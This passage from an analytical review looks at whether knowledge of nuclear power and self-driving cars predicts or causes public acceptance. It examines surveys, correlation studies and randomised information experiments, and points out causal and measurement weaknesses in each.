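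A more promising explanation is that the researchers asked about different things. Learning about reactors might make someone less afraid of them but more aware of what they cost or how long the waste lasts. That person would answer a question about danger more favorably and a question about building new plants less favorably. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody has tested it on these studies. Ho and colleagues found a correlation of −0.04 between knowledge and perceived risk, which they could not distinguish from zero.

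Allum and colleagues' estimate for science literacy deserves more confidence because they analysed representative surveys with a single method. But Ho and colleagues' result is a reason not to assume that the link is positive for acceptance as well as for perceived danger. The deficit model depends on a strong link, which neither review found.

Ho and colleagues conclude that values and mental shortcuts shape attitudes to nuclear energy more than knowledge does, but their figures do not fully support this. Trust, the clearest example of a shortcut, had a correlation of 0.13 with acceptance, no stronger than that of knowledge. Perceived benefits and costs had much stronger correlations, but it is odd to treat them simply as shortcuts. The belief that nuclear power helps to limit climate change, for example, is a belief about carbon emissions, which are a matter of fact. Someone who already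 likes nuclear power may also credit it with benefits for that reason, as the affect heuristic predicts. A defender of the deficit model could cite the link between perceived benefits and acceptance as evidence that factual beliefs matter, but would then have to explain why knowledge and perceived benefits had a correlation of only −0.01, though this comes from just two studies.

### A quiz about radiation

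A quiz on radiation may be a better test than a general science quiz. In 1992, the polling firm MORI asked 1,437 British adults whether statements such as "Radiation causes acid rain" were true or false, then sorted them into six groups by score. In the best-informed group, 68 per cent favoured generating electricity from nuclear power. Support fell with each lower-scoring group, to 52, 37, 29, 23 and finally 17 per cent. The figures come from an undated paper by Middlemiss, *Research by British Nuclear Industry Forum into Public Support for Nuclear Power*.

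The difference between 68 and 17 per cent is far bigger than one would expect from a coefficient of 0.12. Domain-specific knowledge may matter much more than science literacy, as the deficit model's defenders say. But the figures are not adjusted for sex, education or politics, and Middlemiss does not say how many people were in each group. If few people were at the extremes, the contrast describes only a small part of the public.

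The quiz may have measured attitudes as well as knowledge. Someone who dislikes nuclear power and does not know what causes acid rain may guess that radiation does, while a supporter who knows just as little may guess that it does not and get the point. If many of the false statements blamed radiation for something, opponents who guessed would have scored worse than supporters who guessed, and the quiz would have shown a link between scores and support even among people who knew nothing. A fairer quiz would include false statements that favor nuclear power, such as that reactors produce no long-lived waste.

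Middlemiss, writing on behalf of the nuclear industry, acknowledged that the research showed a correlation and not "a clear causative link". He still called the research a powerful justification for the industry's advertising and educational work, but it justifies that work only if the link is causal.

### Waste and party politics

British people's attitudes to nuclear power also vary with their politics. *Attitudes as an Expression of Knowledge and "Political Anchoring"* (Costa-Font, Rudisill and Mossialos, 2008) uses data on 1,009 people in Britain who were interviewed in early 2005 for a European survey on radioactive waste. The survey covered what people knew about the waste, how well informed they felt, whom they trusted, and where they placed themselves politically.

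Costa-Font and colleagues use "political anchoring" to mean that people who feel unable to judge an energy policy start from their political side's position and adjust it only a little when they learn something new. They found that attitudes to nuclear power were highly political. Attitudes were also associated with how much people trusted those who provide information about waste and how well informed they felt.

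The effect of knowing about radioactive waste depended on what people believed about the consequences of nuclear energy. Two people might both know, for example, that some waste stays dangerous for thousands of years. One believes that nuclear power will help limit climate change and thinks that benefit justifies the waste. The other doubts that it will help and sees a danger with no benefit to offset it. Teaching both of them more about waste could leave them disagreeing as much as before.

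People whose views on nuclear power are anchored in their politics may still take the facts into account. Some may have chosen a party because of its environmental policy, in which case their opinion of nuclear power came before their politics. Costa-Font and colleagues also observe that some of the opposition comes from knowledgeable people who understand the risks of different energy sources. If so, ignorance cannot explain all of the opposition.

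### Opponents who feel sure

The quiz results don't show how much people think they know. A 2022 study by Light and colleagues compared people's actual knowledge with how much they thought they knew on seven subjects where many people reject the scientific consensus. Overall, the strongest opponents of the consensus scored lowest on factual questions but rated their own understanding highest.

Nuclear power was one of the seven subjects, but the pattern did not hold equally for all of them, so the average doesn't establish that opponents of nuclear power are overconfident. Nuclear power also differs from evolution or the Big Bang because scientists can agree on how much radiation a power station releases and still disagree about whether to build one. Someone can oppose new reactors because of their cost without rejecting any scientific finding about radiation.

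The confidence may have more to do with strong opinions than with opposition. For *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* (2023), Fonseca, Pettitt and colleagues asked 2,051 adults in Britain whether people exaggerate the benefits of genetic science and whether those in charge of it can be trusted. People with strong views in either direction felt they understood the science better than people with moderate views. Only the most positive people's scores on twelve true-or-false questions justified that feeling. The most negative groups were very small (47 people on the trust question and 29 on the other), so the researchers repeatedly drew samples with equal numbers from every group. The pattern almost always remained.

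These findings partly support the deficit model, since the strongest opponents knew less. But the model usually describes people who fear what they don't understand, and many of these opponents think they understand it well. Fonseca and colleagues give the example of someone who falsely believes that only genetically modified tomatoes contain genes. That person might reasonably worry that the genes could get into anyone who eats one, as a pesticide might.

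An opponent like this does lack knowledge, so correcting the belief could still work. But this is harder than the deficit model suggests, because general facts about nuclear plants would not change the belief. It is also possible that opposing nuclear power makes people feel they understand it. People who have argued against a power station for years may come to feel like experts on it, regardless of how much they have learned.

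### Why a correlation cannot settle the cause

People may know more about a technology because they already like it, and something else might also produce both knowledge and support. Allum and colleagues could adjust for age, sex and education because every survey asked about them, but three other influences remain:

- Interest in technology leads people to read about it, and may make them like it whether or not they remember what they read.
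- Trust in scientists makes people readier to accept both a scientist's facts and a scientist's reassurance. Someone who thinks the nuclear industry lies may refuse to believe that some radioactivity is natural, and the quiz will mark this as ignorance.
- Education changes more than a count of school years can capture. It affects what jobs people get, whom they meet and whether a new industry is likely to benefit them.

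Studies of nuclear workers have the same weakness. According to research that Costa-Font and colleagues cite, power station workers who knew less about radiation thought it riskier. Knowledge may have reassured the better-informed workers, but people who fear radiation may also avoid the jobs in which they would learn about it, or leave them sooner.

The problem also arises when researchers compare whole countries. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Public Attitudes to Nuclear Power* (2010) found that people in countries with nuclear power stations knew more about the subject and supported it more, but cautioned that "Which comes first is not clear." Countries whose people already favoured nuclear power may have been quicker to build stations, which then brought jobs, school visits and news coverage that people learned from. In such a country, knowledge and support could go together even if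 learning facts had never changed anyone's mind.

Panel data, collected by interviewing the same people several times, would help to show whether knowledge or support comes first. If learning leads to support, people whose quiz scores rise between two interviews should become more favourable afterwards. If support leads to learning, people should learn more after they become more favourable. Researchers would compare each person's answers with that person's earlier ones, so a lasting trait, such as having grown up near a power station, could not explain the change.

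Such a study would have to run for a long time, because most adults' general knowledge of science changes little in a year or two, and on a short quiz a few lucky guesses could outweigh any real learning. People might also do better the second time because they remembered the questions. One study that Ho and colleagues included followed opinion from before the 2011 Fukushima accident to after it, but it was about how the accident affected acceptance, not how learning did.

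Even with panel data, something other than knowledge could explain why people's support grew. If a company opens a visitor centre in a town and hires two hundred people there, the residents may learn more about reactors and like them better, but the liking could come from the jobs. Only a randomised experiment can rule out such explanations.

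## Do people who know more accept self-driving cars more?

Few surveys can show whether people who know more about self-driving vehicles are readier to accept them, because most polls measure only acceptance.

### Opinion in 2026

Britons were the most reluctant of the eight nationalities in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, with 73 per cent uneasy about driverless cars. YouGov (2026) asked 5,168 British adults in January whether Britain should allow cars with no human driver on its roads, and 62 per cent said no, while 20 per cent said yes. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,000 Britons to choose between two taxis that were equally cheap and convenient. The one with a human driver was chosen by 85 per cent, and the driverless one by 6 per cent. The question left out safety, so some of the 85 per cent may have thought the driverless taxi was dangerous,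 while others may just like having a driver.

Americans are not much keener. In February 2026, Pew Research Center found that 71 per cent would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable riding in a driverless car, and only 7 per cent would be very or extremely comfortable. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May poll of 1,112 American adults, found that 32 per cent were enthusiastic about the development of such cars and 61 per cent were not.

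Los Angeles is a more revealing case because Waymo's robotaxis already operate there. Researchers at the University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County between February and May. According to *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026), a local news report, 5 per cent had used a robotaxi in the past year. Only 9 per cent considered vehicles such as Waymo's safe from crashes, the lowest rating for any means of transport in the survey.

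The Los Angeles finding fits the deficit model better than the 2026 Texas poll does, because Angelenos were judging the kind of vehicle that has the good crash record, while Texans were judging the technology in general. The researchers couldn't tell whether people distrusted Waymo's technology or how other drivers would react to it. Waymo's figures are relevant to both concerns because they include every crash, regardless of who caused it.

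The same people viewed robotaxis more favourably when asked about crime. Some 23 per cent rated them safe from harassment or crime, compared with 17 per cent for Uber and Lyft. Among women, the figures were 21 and 13 per cent. A woman going home alone from a party may choose a robotaxi partly because it has no driver.

Companies had planned to launch robotaxis in London in 2026. The Greater London Authority, the city's government, commissioned a poll of 1,053 residents in June, which found 42 per cent opposed to self-driving passenger vehicles in the city and 29 per cent in favour. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most Londoners were uncomfortable with the cars, though they tended to think the cars would one day be as safe as human-driven ones.

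These two opinions are compatible, and both the deficit model and its psychological rival can explain them. Someone may be uncomfortable because she thinks the cars aren't safe yet, and Waymo's record might persuade her that in some American cities they already are. Or she may expect to be uncomfortable however safe the cars become. To distinguish between these explanations, a pollster would have to ask people whether they think the cars are safe now, and then see how many of those who say yes would still refuse to ride.

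Most Londoners would be comfortable on self-driving trains and Tubes, especially with a member of staff on board, according to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology*. People may be responding sensibly to the fact that trains are easier to automate than cars, since they run on rails and don't have to avoid cyclists. But Londoners may also be used to driverless trains, which have run on the Docklands Light Railway for decades.

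These percentages depend heavily on the question asked. In *Driverless Futures?*, Tennant, Stares and colleagues (2022) surveyed 4,860 people in the UK about self-driving vehicles at the end of 2021. When asked whether the technology should be developed, 52 per cent said yes or maybe yes, but only 24 per cent would have been comfortable riding in one. People can support developing the technology without wanting to ride in it yet, so the same survey could support a headline that half the public "accepts" self-driving vehicles or one that three-quarters don't.

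### What people say they are worried about

The London poll also asked about concerns, and people could give more than one. The most common were these:

| Concern | Londoners who named it |
|---|---|
| Coping with unexpected situations, such as emergencies | 48% |
| Danger on the road or collisions | 41% |
| Technical failure | 39% |
| No human driver | 28% |
| New and not fully tested | 28% |
| Job losses | 25% |
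| Hacking | 13% |
| Cost | 12% |
| Privacy | 7% |
| More congestion | 6% |

Jobs come sixth in the Greater London Authority's list, although Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, reports that British people fear job losses most. When Tennant's team asked people to write down what first came to mind, only 1 per cent mentioned jobs, and 4 per cent did when asked why the technology should or shouldn't be developed.

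The surveys covered different people at different times, and job losses may have become a more obvious worry as robotaxis approached London. But the form of the question probably matters too. Someone asked whether he is worried about taxi drivers losing their jobs may well say yes, even if he would never have thought of it himself and it has nothing to do with why he won't ride in a self-driving car. A list reminds people of concerns, while an open-ended question records only those they already had in mind. Campaigners who want to know what would change people's minds should therefore pay more attention to the open-ended answers, though a government deciding what to do about taxi drivers shouldn't ignore a worry because people needed reminding of it.

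About 54 per cent of Tennant's respondents mentioned safety when they wrote their first reaction in the blank box, mostly to say that the vehicles were dangerous or frightening. Another 15 per cent raised reliability or trust, and 8 per cent raised control. Some people also approved of the technology on safety grounds. When respondents explained whether it should be developed, 13 per cent thought it would make the roads safer, while 21 per cent judged it unsafe. Nearly a quarter said it would be useful, for example to older or disabled people.

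### Which worries could information answer?

The most common worries in London are about how well the vehicles drive, which is a factual question. People worried about collisions can look at Waymo's injury rates, but those worried about emergencies need other evidence, such as how often the vehicles get in the way of fire engines. Some of this evidence may not exist yet. Waymo's record comes from American cities, and Londoners can reasonably ask for results from London before calling the technology tested.

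Worries about accountability are partly about facts. One of Tennant's respondents wrote that "there's needs to be someone to take responsibility". If the law already makes the company liable for a crash, telling people so may be enough, but otherwise their worry is correct and the remedy is to change the law. Almost everyone wanted accountability, with 91 per cent agreeing that companies must be able to explain what their vehicles did and 92 per cent that investigators must have all the data after a collision. Seventy-two per cent rejected the idea that the people inside should be free to leave the scene because they weren't driving.

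Many people also doubted the institutions that would hold companies to account. 57 per cent had little or no confidence in national governments to regulate the introduction of self-driving vehicles, and 40 per cent did not trust the companies to make them safe, while 25 per cent did. A regulator's good record might reduce these doubts, but explaining how the sensors work won't. In the March 2026 survey reported in Highways News' *Britons ‘cautious but curious’ about driverless taxis*, awareness of robotaxis was already high, but a clear majority wanted government and regulators to act before the services expanded, and more publicity wouldn't meet that demand.

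Other objections would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Some people want a human at the wheel, or don't want drivers to lose their jobs. Some care about who operates the cars. In an April 2026 Opinium poll, 41 per cent of people in the UK said they would let only companies from the UK or allied countries operate driverless vehicles on British roads. Others like driving as it is. In a survey of European drivers, Tennant, Stares and Howard (2019), in *Public discomfort at the prospect of autonomous vehicles*, found that people who enjoyed driving were less favourable to self-driving cars, as were those who cared most about being considerate to other drivers.

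The most common reasons people give are about safety, which fits the deficit model, but these may not be their real reasons. People don't always know why they dislike something, and "it's dangerous" is an easy thing to write in a box. In the 2022 survey, 861 people set a low standard for self-driving vehicles, saying either that the vehicles need only be as safe as the average human driver or that it didn't matter how safe they were. More than half of these people had already volunteered that the vehicles were unsafe. Tennant and colleagues suspect that many of them didn't want the technology and weren't interested in imagining it. That would explain the people who said safety didn't matter. It is less convincing for the others, who may have believed that the vehicles drove worse than the average human and so didn't meet even this low standard.

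People's trust in a company may also have little to do with the concerns they state. Only 17 per cent of Londoners trusted the companies with personal data, but just 7 per cent named privacy as a concern. Most people who distrust the companies with their data evidently think about something other than privacy when they consider robotaxis.

### People who have heard more

The 2022 survey also included a weak measure of knowledge. Before defining self-driving vehicles, the researchers asked people how much they had heard or read about them, how often they had talked about them and how often they had searched for information. They combined the answers into a score from 0 to 7, but didn't check whether what people had heard was true, so someone who had read many false rumours could score as highly as an engineer. The score is closer to subjective knowledge, mixed with interest, than to objective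 knowledge.

People with higher scores had more favourable first reactions:

| Score | People | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 322 | 57% | 30% | 13% |
| 1 | 1,369 | 64% | 28% | 8% |
| 2 | 1,337 | 61% | 27% | 13% |
| 3 | 822 | 54% | 29% | 18% |
| 4 | 604 | 45% | 33% | 23% |
| 5 | 205 | 31% | 40% | 30% |
| 6 | 118 | 23% | 48% | 30% |
| 7 | 83 | 12% | 49% | 39% |

The researchers summarised the link with a statistic called gamma. Among all pairs of respondents who differ in both score and attitude, gamma is the share in which the higher scorer is more favourable, minus the share in which the higher scorer is less favourable. For first reactions it was 0.24, which means that the higher scorer was more favourable in 62 per cent of these pairs. For the other four attitudes measured, it ranged from 0.25 to 0.34.

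Gamma leaves out tied pairs, so it is usually higher than an ordinary correlation. The figures in the table imply a correlation of about 0.23, so the score accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in first reactions. Science literacy accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in attitudes to science in general, but Allum and colleagues adjusted that estimate for age, sex and education, whereas the 5 per cent figure is unadjusted. Men were considerably more favourable than women, and if they also read more about cars, part of the link reflects sex rather than knowledge.

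The direction of cause is even less clear with this score than with a quiz, because the score counts how often people talk about self-driving cars and search for information about them, and people who already like the idea are more likely to do both.

General optimism about technology had a much stronger link. Its gammas ranged from 0.47 to 0.62, and its correlation with the tone of people's reasons for or against development was about 0.50, which would account for a quarter of the variation. This doesn't explain very much, though, because people who like new technology in general would be expected to like self-driving vehicles too.

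Tennant's team gave a similar questionnaire to 80 people they considered experts, mostly their own contacts and people those contacts suggested. On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts rated their comfort with riding in a self-driving vehicle at 3.84 on average, compared with 2.37 for the British public. This gap fits the deficit model, but it could also arise because people who think self-driving vehicles are a bad idea seldom choose to work on them. The experts' general views also resembled those of the most technologically optimistic tenth of men in the public samples, which suggests that people can be just as enthusiastic without the expertise.

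The experts and the public also disagreed about whether to keep self-driving and human-driven vehicles on separate stretches of road. Among the experts, 74 per cent rejected the idea, compared with 29 per cent of the public. This may be because the experts know more about whether mixing the two is safe, because they mind less about changing the roads to suit self-driving vehicles, or both.

Tennant and colleagues note that companies often expect greater awareness to resolve the public's discomfort, and say their surveys suggest it won't. The data don't establish this. The people who had heard the most were the most comfortable, as the companies would expect, and because the surveys interviewed each person only once, they can't show whether hearing more would change how comfortable the others are. The researchers have better support for their point that many concerns are about control, fairness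 and regulation, which awareness doesn't address.

### Two studies of many countries

The earlier survey by Tennant and colleagues covered 11,827 drivers in eleven European countries in 2016, but its statistical models did not include a measure of knowledge. The closest variable was whether people had, or would like to have, driver assistance and similar technology in their own cars, though people can want this technology without understanding it. This variable had a correlation of 0.24 with favourable views of self-driving cars. Optimism about technology had a correlation of 0.26 with favourable views, about half the figure implied by the later British survey, though the two studies used different questions.

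The survey gives a small hint about how unfamiliarity affects acceptance. The researchers asked people how comfortable they would be using a self-driving car, then asked again after many more questions about such cars. The average rose from 3.54 to 3.74 on a seven-point scale. A quarter of people became more comfortable, 13 per cent became less so, and the rest gave the same answer. The researchers had given them only a short description of the cars, so the rise seems to have come from thinking about the idea, or from guessing what the researchers hoped to hear. When asked directly how their opinions had changed, 27 per cent said they needed more information to decide. The deficit model may fit these people at least, because they had no settled objection and said they lacked information.

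The most recent of these studies, *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (Saravanos, 2026), reanalyses existing data on 18,603 drivers in 17 countries. The cars could drive themselves, for example on a motorway, while the driver did something else. Unlike driverless robotaxis, they needed a driver who was ready to take over when alerted.

The original questionnaire had a section on knowledge of automated driving, but Saravanos did not use knowledge to predict who would want such a car. The closest measure in the analysis was experience, meaning how many of nine driver assistance systems, such as parking assistance or automatic emergency braking, respondents said they had used. Its standardised coefficient was 0.028, which is close to zero. The coefficients for finding the car useful (0.382) and for thinking that people who matter to the respondent would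 approve (0.331) were more than ten times as large.

This result doesn't prove that knowledge is irrelevant, because the analysis estimates the link between experience and intending to use the car among people who find it equally useful, equally enjoyable and so on. Suppose a woman tries parking assistance, learns that it works, decides that automated cars would be useful and then wants one. Her experience has changed her mind, but the whole change is counted in the analysis as an effect of usefulness. The answers about usefulness and about intending to use the car were also so strongly related that the two sets of questions may have measured almost the same thing. If so, finding the car useful does little to explain why people intend to use it.

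Another problem with the sample is that the survey companies excluded people who answered "I don't know" to every knowledge question. This is a sensible way to remove people who click through a survey without reading it, but it also removes people who really know nothing, the people the deficit model is about.

J.D. Power tested people's knowledge only by asking them to pick out a correct description of full automation. It found that average understanding rose nationally while average confidence did not, but these averages don't show whether the people who answered correctly were more confident than those who didn't.

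### People who know less about AI may like it more

Some research on artificial intelligence suggests that knowledge could even reduce acceptance. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel compare both countries and individuals, and report that people who know less about AI are typically more willing to use it. According to the researchers, AI seemed more magical to people who knew less, though they didn't think it was more capable or more ethical than other people did. When a program writes a poem, someone who doesn't know how it does so may be awed, while someone who knows that it works by predicting words is less impressed.

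If this were true of self-driving cars, a campaign explaining how they work would put people off them, which would be stronger evidence against the deficit model than finding no link between knowledge and acceptance. The researchers warn that demystifying AI could make it less appealing. That isn't necessarily a reason to withhold information, since people might judge a product better once they stop thinking it is magic.

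The finding may not carry over to self-driving cars, for several reasons. The link depended on the task, and was found where the task seemed to need distinctively human qualities. It is hard to say whether driving is such a task. People don't usually think of routine manoeuvres, such as changing lanes, as needing those qualities. But 60 per cent of respondents in the 2022 British survey worried that self-driving vehicles would lack human common sense, and 91 per cent thought that being considerate on the road mattered as much as following the rules. If people see driving as a human skill, a self-driving car might inspire awe. It might also inspire terror, because mistakes in driving can injure or kill people in a way that mistakes in writing a poem can't.

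In the British survey too, people who claimed to know more about self-driving vehicles were more favourable towards them. The only exception was that people who had heard nothing about them were slightly less negative than those who had heard a little. It is more likely that the first group had no opinion yet than that they were in awe. In Los Angeles, people with degrees were more likely to have used a robotaxi, though this may just be because they had more money for taxis.

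None of this directly contradicts Tully, Longoni and Appel, because knowing about AI, having heard of self-driving cars and having a degree are different things. A retired bus driver, for example, may follow every robotaxi launch without knowing what a neural network is. Attitudes to AI also vary a great deal with what the AI is for, as Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) point out in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, a review of 251 studies, only ten of which were about self-driving vehicles. They add that support for AI is "not merely a function of knowledge or technological literacy". This is probably right, but they say it while defining their terms, not as a result of their review.

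### What a decisive survey would measure

In September 2026, King's College London's *School for Government awarded grant to study public trust in automated vehicles* announced research in the UK, on the grounds that policymakers need robust evidence about public attitudes before the vehicles arrive. To settle whether people who know more about self-driving cars accept them more, a survey would need to test that specific knowledge properly. It could ask whether robotaxis injure people more or less often than human drivers, whether every operator publishes its mileage, and whether anyone can already buy a car that never needs a driver. Some of the wrong answers should make the vehicles look better than they are, to avoid the possible bias of the British radiation quiz.

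People should also say how sure they are of each answer. This would help separate those who have never heard of Waymo's record from those who have heard of it and think it is a lie, since both will get the question wrong. A fact sheet might help the first group but probably not the second. The survey should measure science literacy and knowledge of AI separately, and the sample should include people who answer "don't know" to everything.

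Measuring acceptance also takes more than one question. Someone might refuse to ride in a self-driving car but be happy to let others do so, or might ride in one every day and still want the city to limit their number. Researchers could also offer respondents a free robotaxi ride and record who takes it, since people may not act as they say they would.

With good measurements, the survey would need only about 400 people, chosen at random, to give researchers a good chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.14. They would need many more to study the most interesting group, the people who know the crash record and believe it. If the deficit model is right about most opponents, few people in this group should refuse to ride because they think the cars are dangerous, and opposition in general should be much rarer among them than among similar people who don't know the record. If many of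 them are as opposed as everyone else, ignorance of the crash record can't be the reason they object.

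## Does giving people information change their minds?

The deficit model's third claim is that teaching people about a technology makes them more favourable to it. Randomised experiments are the best test of this claim because, unlike surveys, they can show whether learning causes support.

In a typical experiment, researchers survey people about a technology, give a random half a text about it and the other half, the control group, a text about something else, then repeat the survey. They need the control group because answers can change even when nobody has learned anything. In the 2016 survey of European drivers, for example, people became more comfortable with self-driving cars just from filling in the questionnaire. If both groups' answers change by the same amount, the text about the technology made no difference.

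Studies without random assignment can easily overstate the effect of information. In *Public perceptions of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2023), CARRS-Q, a road safety research centre in Queensland, reports that people who saw a message and a demonstration of a self-driving prototype trusted such vehicles more than a control group did. But the first group had chosen to attend the demonstration, while the control group answered an online survey. CARRS-Q acknowledges that people who come to see a self-driving car may be unusually interested in one.

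### Belief, attitude and behaviour

Information can correct a belief, change an attitude or change behaviour, and researchers need to measure these separately. A man who learns that reactors emit little carbon has corrected a belief. If he then wants more reactors, his attitude has changed. If he votes for a candidate who promises to build one, his behaviour has changed too. The deficit model holds only if correcting people's beliefs changes their attitudes.

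Information doesn't always change people's minds. Deryugina and Shurchkov (2016), in *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change*, tested a consensus message, which tells people how many scientists agree about something. People who received it became more likely to believe that humans are changing the climate, but not more supportive of climate policy or more willing to donate to the cause.

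Sometimes even people's own beliefs about the subject stay the same. Kerr and Wilson (2018), in *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, randomly assigned 696 psychology students in New Zealand to read one of four short messages or none. Each message gave the percentage of scientists who agree that humans are causing climate change, or that genetically modified food is safe to eat. The students estimated the level of agreement before and after, then rated their own belief from 1 to 7. Three of the messages had these results:

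| Message | Estimated agreement before | Estimated agreement after | Own belief | Own belief in control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% of climate scientists agree | 79% | 92% | 5.47 | 5.44 |
| 63% of climate scientists agree | 79% | 67% | 5.44 | 5.44 |
| 97% of food scientists agree | 57% | 87% | 4.37 | 4.02 |

The climate messages changed what students thought scientists believed, but not the students' own beliefs. Most students already accepted that humans are changing the climate, so the 97 per cent message had little room to persuade them. They were less sure about genetically modified food, and the message about it raised their belief in its safety by about 0.3 standard deviations. This fits the suggestion that the deficit model works better for undecided people than for those with settled opinions.

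In the food message, Kerr and Wilson told students that "a recent survey" had found 97 per cent agreement among food scientists, but they had borrowed the number from climate science, and nobody had measured the real level of agreement. The invented statistic still made the students more confident. An experiment can show that people respond to what they are told without showing that they know more than before.

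### Messages about nuclear power

In 2026, researchers published a similar experiment on nuclear power, with 1,634 Americans recruited through a website for small paid tasks. Each participant guessed what percentage of a group supported expanding nuclear power, saw the real figure for five seconds and guessed again. Some guessed about scientists, and others about Democrats or Republicans. The real figure for scientists was 65 per cent.

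The scientists message corrected a belief. The published averages imply that people who read it raised their guesses by about 12 percentage points, compared with about 3 points for people who read about a political party.

The effect on attitudes is much less clear. Participants rated nuclear energy on scales such as "dirty" to "clean". The researchers estimated that the message about scientists, by raising people's guesses, made attitudes 0.11 points less favourable, about a tenth of a standard deviation. They had expected people who raised their guesses to become more favourable. They suggest that people may feel bad when they discover how far their views are from scientists' views.

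A simpler explanation is that people's existing attitudes influenced their first guesses. The researchers randomly assigned the messages, but they couldn't randomly assign how wrong those guesses were. Someone who dislikes nuclear power may assume that few scientists support it, so she has to raise her guess a long way when she reads the real figure. She would then have a large correction and a low opinion of nuclear power, even if the message had no effect on that opinion. Comparing the average attitudes of people who read different messages would avoid this problem, but the researchers don't report that comparison. Every participant read a message, so the experiment also can't show how any message compares with no message.

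In another result, people who read about their own party raised their guesses about 7 points less than people who read about the other party. The researchers liken this to a "backfire effect", in which a message moves people the wrong way. But a Democrat who had overestimated support among Democrats would be learning from the message if she lowered her guess after reading the true figure.

People would learn little about reactors from even a perfect consensus message. Whether to expand nuclear power is partly a judgement about costs and risks, and about a third of the scientists did not support expansion, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the experts disagree.

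Facts about nuclear power itself seem to have a much larger effect in a test by the industry's pollster. Bisconti (2025), in *Information Showing that Nuclear Energy is the Most Reliable Clean Energy Source*, asked 1,000 Americans which clean energy source was the most reliable, and 30 per cent chose nuclear. All respondents then saw a chart of capacity factors, which compare the electricity a plant produces with what it would produce if it always ran at full power. Nuclear ranked first and solar last. The share strongly in favour of nuclear energy rose from 29 to 44 per cent, and the share opposed fell from 28 to 15 per cent.

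These are big changes for one chart, but there was no control group, and the second question came after the chart and began "Thinking again", so many people must have realised which answer the pollster wanted. Most of the movement was also among mild opponents, whose share halved from 22 to 11 per cent, while strong opponents fell only from 6 to 4 per cent. The test is decent evidence that people with weak opinions will give a different answer a few minutes later, but not that they will still give it the following month.

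*The World Wants New Nuclear*, a report that favours advanced reactors, also describes many people's opinions as weakly held and says that support rises with more information. But it adds that arguments about nuclear power's role in limiting climate change had relatively little effect, even on the people most alarmed about the climate. This fits poorly with the deficit model, because the belief that reactors emit a lot of carbon is one of the clearest public errors about nuclear power. If the climate argument doesn't much move people who care about emissions, correcting the error may not win many of them over. However, they may not have believed the argument, or may have known it already.

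Information can also reduce support. In *Swaying public opinion on nuclear energy*, Kwok, Yeung and Xu (2017) randomly gave people in Hong Kong one of two questionnaires, identical except that one included pro-nuclear information from local news reports and the other included anti-nuclear information. They estimated that between 5 and 37 per cent of the public switched opinion, depending on how the question was framed.

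Pacific Standard's *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power* describes another experiment, in which Americans designed an electricity supply for 2050 using estimates of how many deaths each energy source causes. The estimates were the same whether or not the sources were named, but people included more nuclear power when the names were hidden. The researchers attributed the difference to dread, as the psychological account would. But people who saw the name may also have thought of waste or weapons, which a count of deaths leaves out, or may not have believed the figures.

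### Two nuclear trials without results

Researchers have registered two more trials, but neither registry entry includes results. *Information and Support for Nuclear Power* (Remes, 2025) describes a survey of Finnish adults about small modular reactors, which are smaller than ordinary reactors and which companies hope to build partly in factories. A random half see a box that explains the reactors and how Finland would regulate them, and mentions open questions such as waste. The others see no box. The trial will measure acceptance, how certain people are of their answers and how many say "don't know", so it may show whether information changes people's opinions or helps them form one. Remes registered it on 17 November 2025, ten days after the planned end of the information phase, so the registration can't prove that Remes chose the outcomes before the answers came in.

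*Correcting Misperceptions about Nuclear Energy* (Smits, 2026) describes a planned trial to correct four misperceptions among Dutch people. Three are that reactors emit as much carbon dioxide as fossil fuels when generating electricity, that they can explode like atomic bombs, and that cooling towers give off radioactive smoke. The fourth is about how much high-level waste the Borssele power station produces. The control group will read a neutral text. The trial will mainly measure how many of four questions on these topics people answer correctly, but also their support for expanding nuclear power and their willingness to live near a plant.

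If the Dutch trial finds no change in attitudes, it may just have been too small, with only 100 to 150 participants. Even with 150, it would have a good chance of detecting an effect only if the effect were almost half a standard deviation, which is larger than the effect of the message about genetically modified food.

In an experiment in six European countries, Biten Butorac, Nicoli and Lalli (2026, *Unpacking public support for nuclear energy*) showed people plans for nuclear projects that varied in features such as price and distance from home. People slightly preferred fusion, which is not yet commercially available, to next-generation fission reactors. The preference was stronger among those who said they understood the difference, and the researchers took this to suggest that information campaigns matter. But they had not randomly assigned that understanding, so the correlation does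 not show that it caused the stronger preference. The experiment gives better evidence about the terms of a project. Low electricity prices raised support more than any other feature, and a company can change its prices without educating the public about the technology.

### Messages about self-driving vehicles

The deficit model does somewhat better in a randomised experiment on shared self-driving vehicles. *Using Online Videos to Improve Attitudes toward Shared Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports results for 436 people in the United States, who in early 2021 watched one of these:

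- a seven-minute explanation of the technology, based on material from PAVE;
- footage of a self-driving vehicle coping with traffic in San Francisco;
- both;
- a control video about how to use services such as Uber.

All three groups that learned about self-driving vehicles came to see them as safer, compared with the control group. The two groups that saw driving footage also became more inclined to use one, but the group that only heard an explanation showed no detectable increase.

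The effects were small. After adjusting for age and other factors, the video people watched accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in how much their safety ratings changed, and about 2 per cent for their intention to ride. (The article gives the first figure as 0.47, but its other statistics imply 0.047.) The average participant went from slightly reluctant to neutral. Everyone answered again in the same session, so the effects may not have lasted.

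The researchers recruited 585 people and removed about a quarter of them, including those who didn't spend enough time on the video or failed questions about it. Removing them makes sense if the aim is to measure a video's effect on people who pay attention. But a public campaign also has to reach people who don't, so its average effect would probably be smaller.

There is less experimental evidence on whether crash figures make people more willing to ride. Liu, Wang and Vincent's Korean test of a much safer self-driving taxi was not fully randomised, because they recruited the people who read about the taxi separately from the comparison group. *Perception of Safety of Automated Vehicles* (2026) reports that average crash rates and official company statements particularly influenced younger adults, though its measure of influence was indirect. Seeing the vehicles as safer is also different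 from wanting to use one, as the people who watched only the explanatory video showed.

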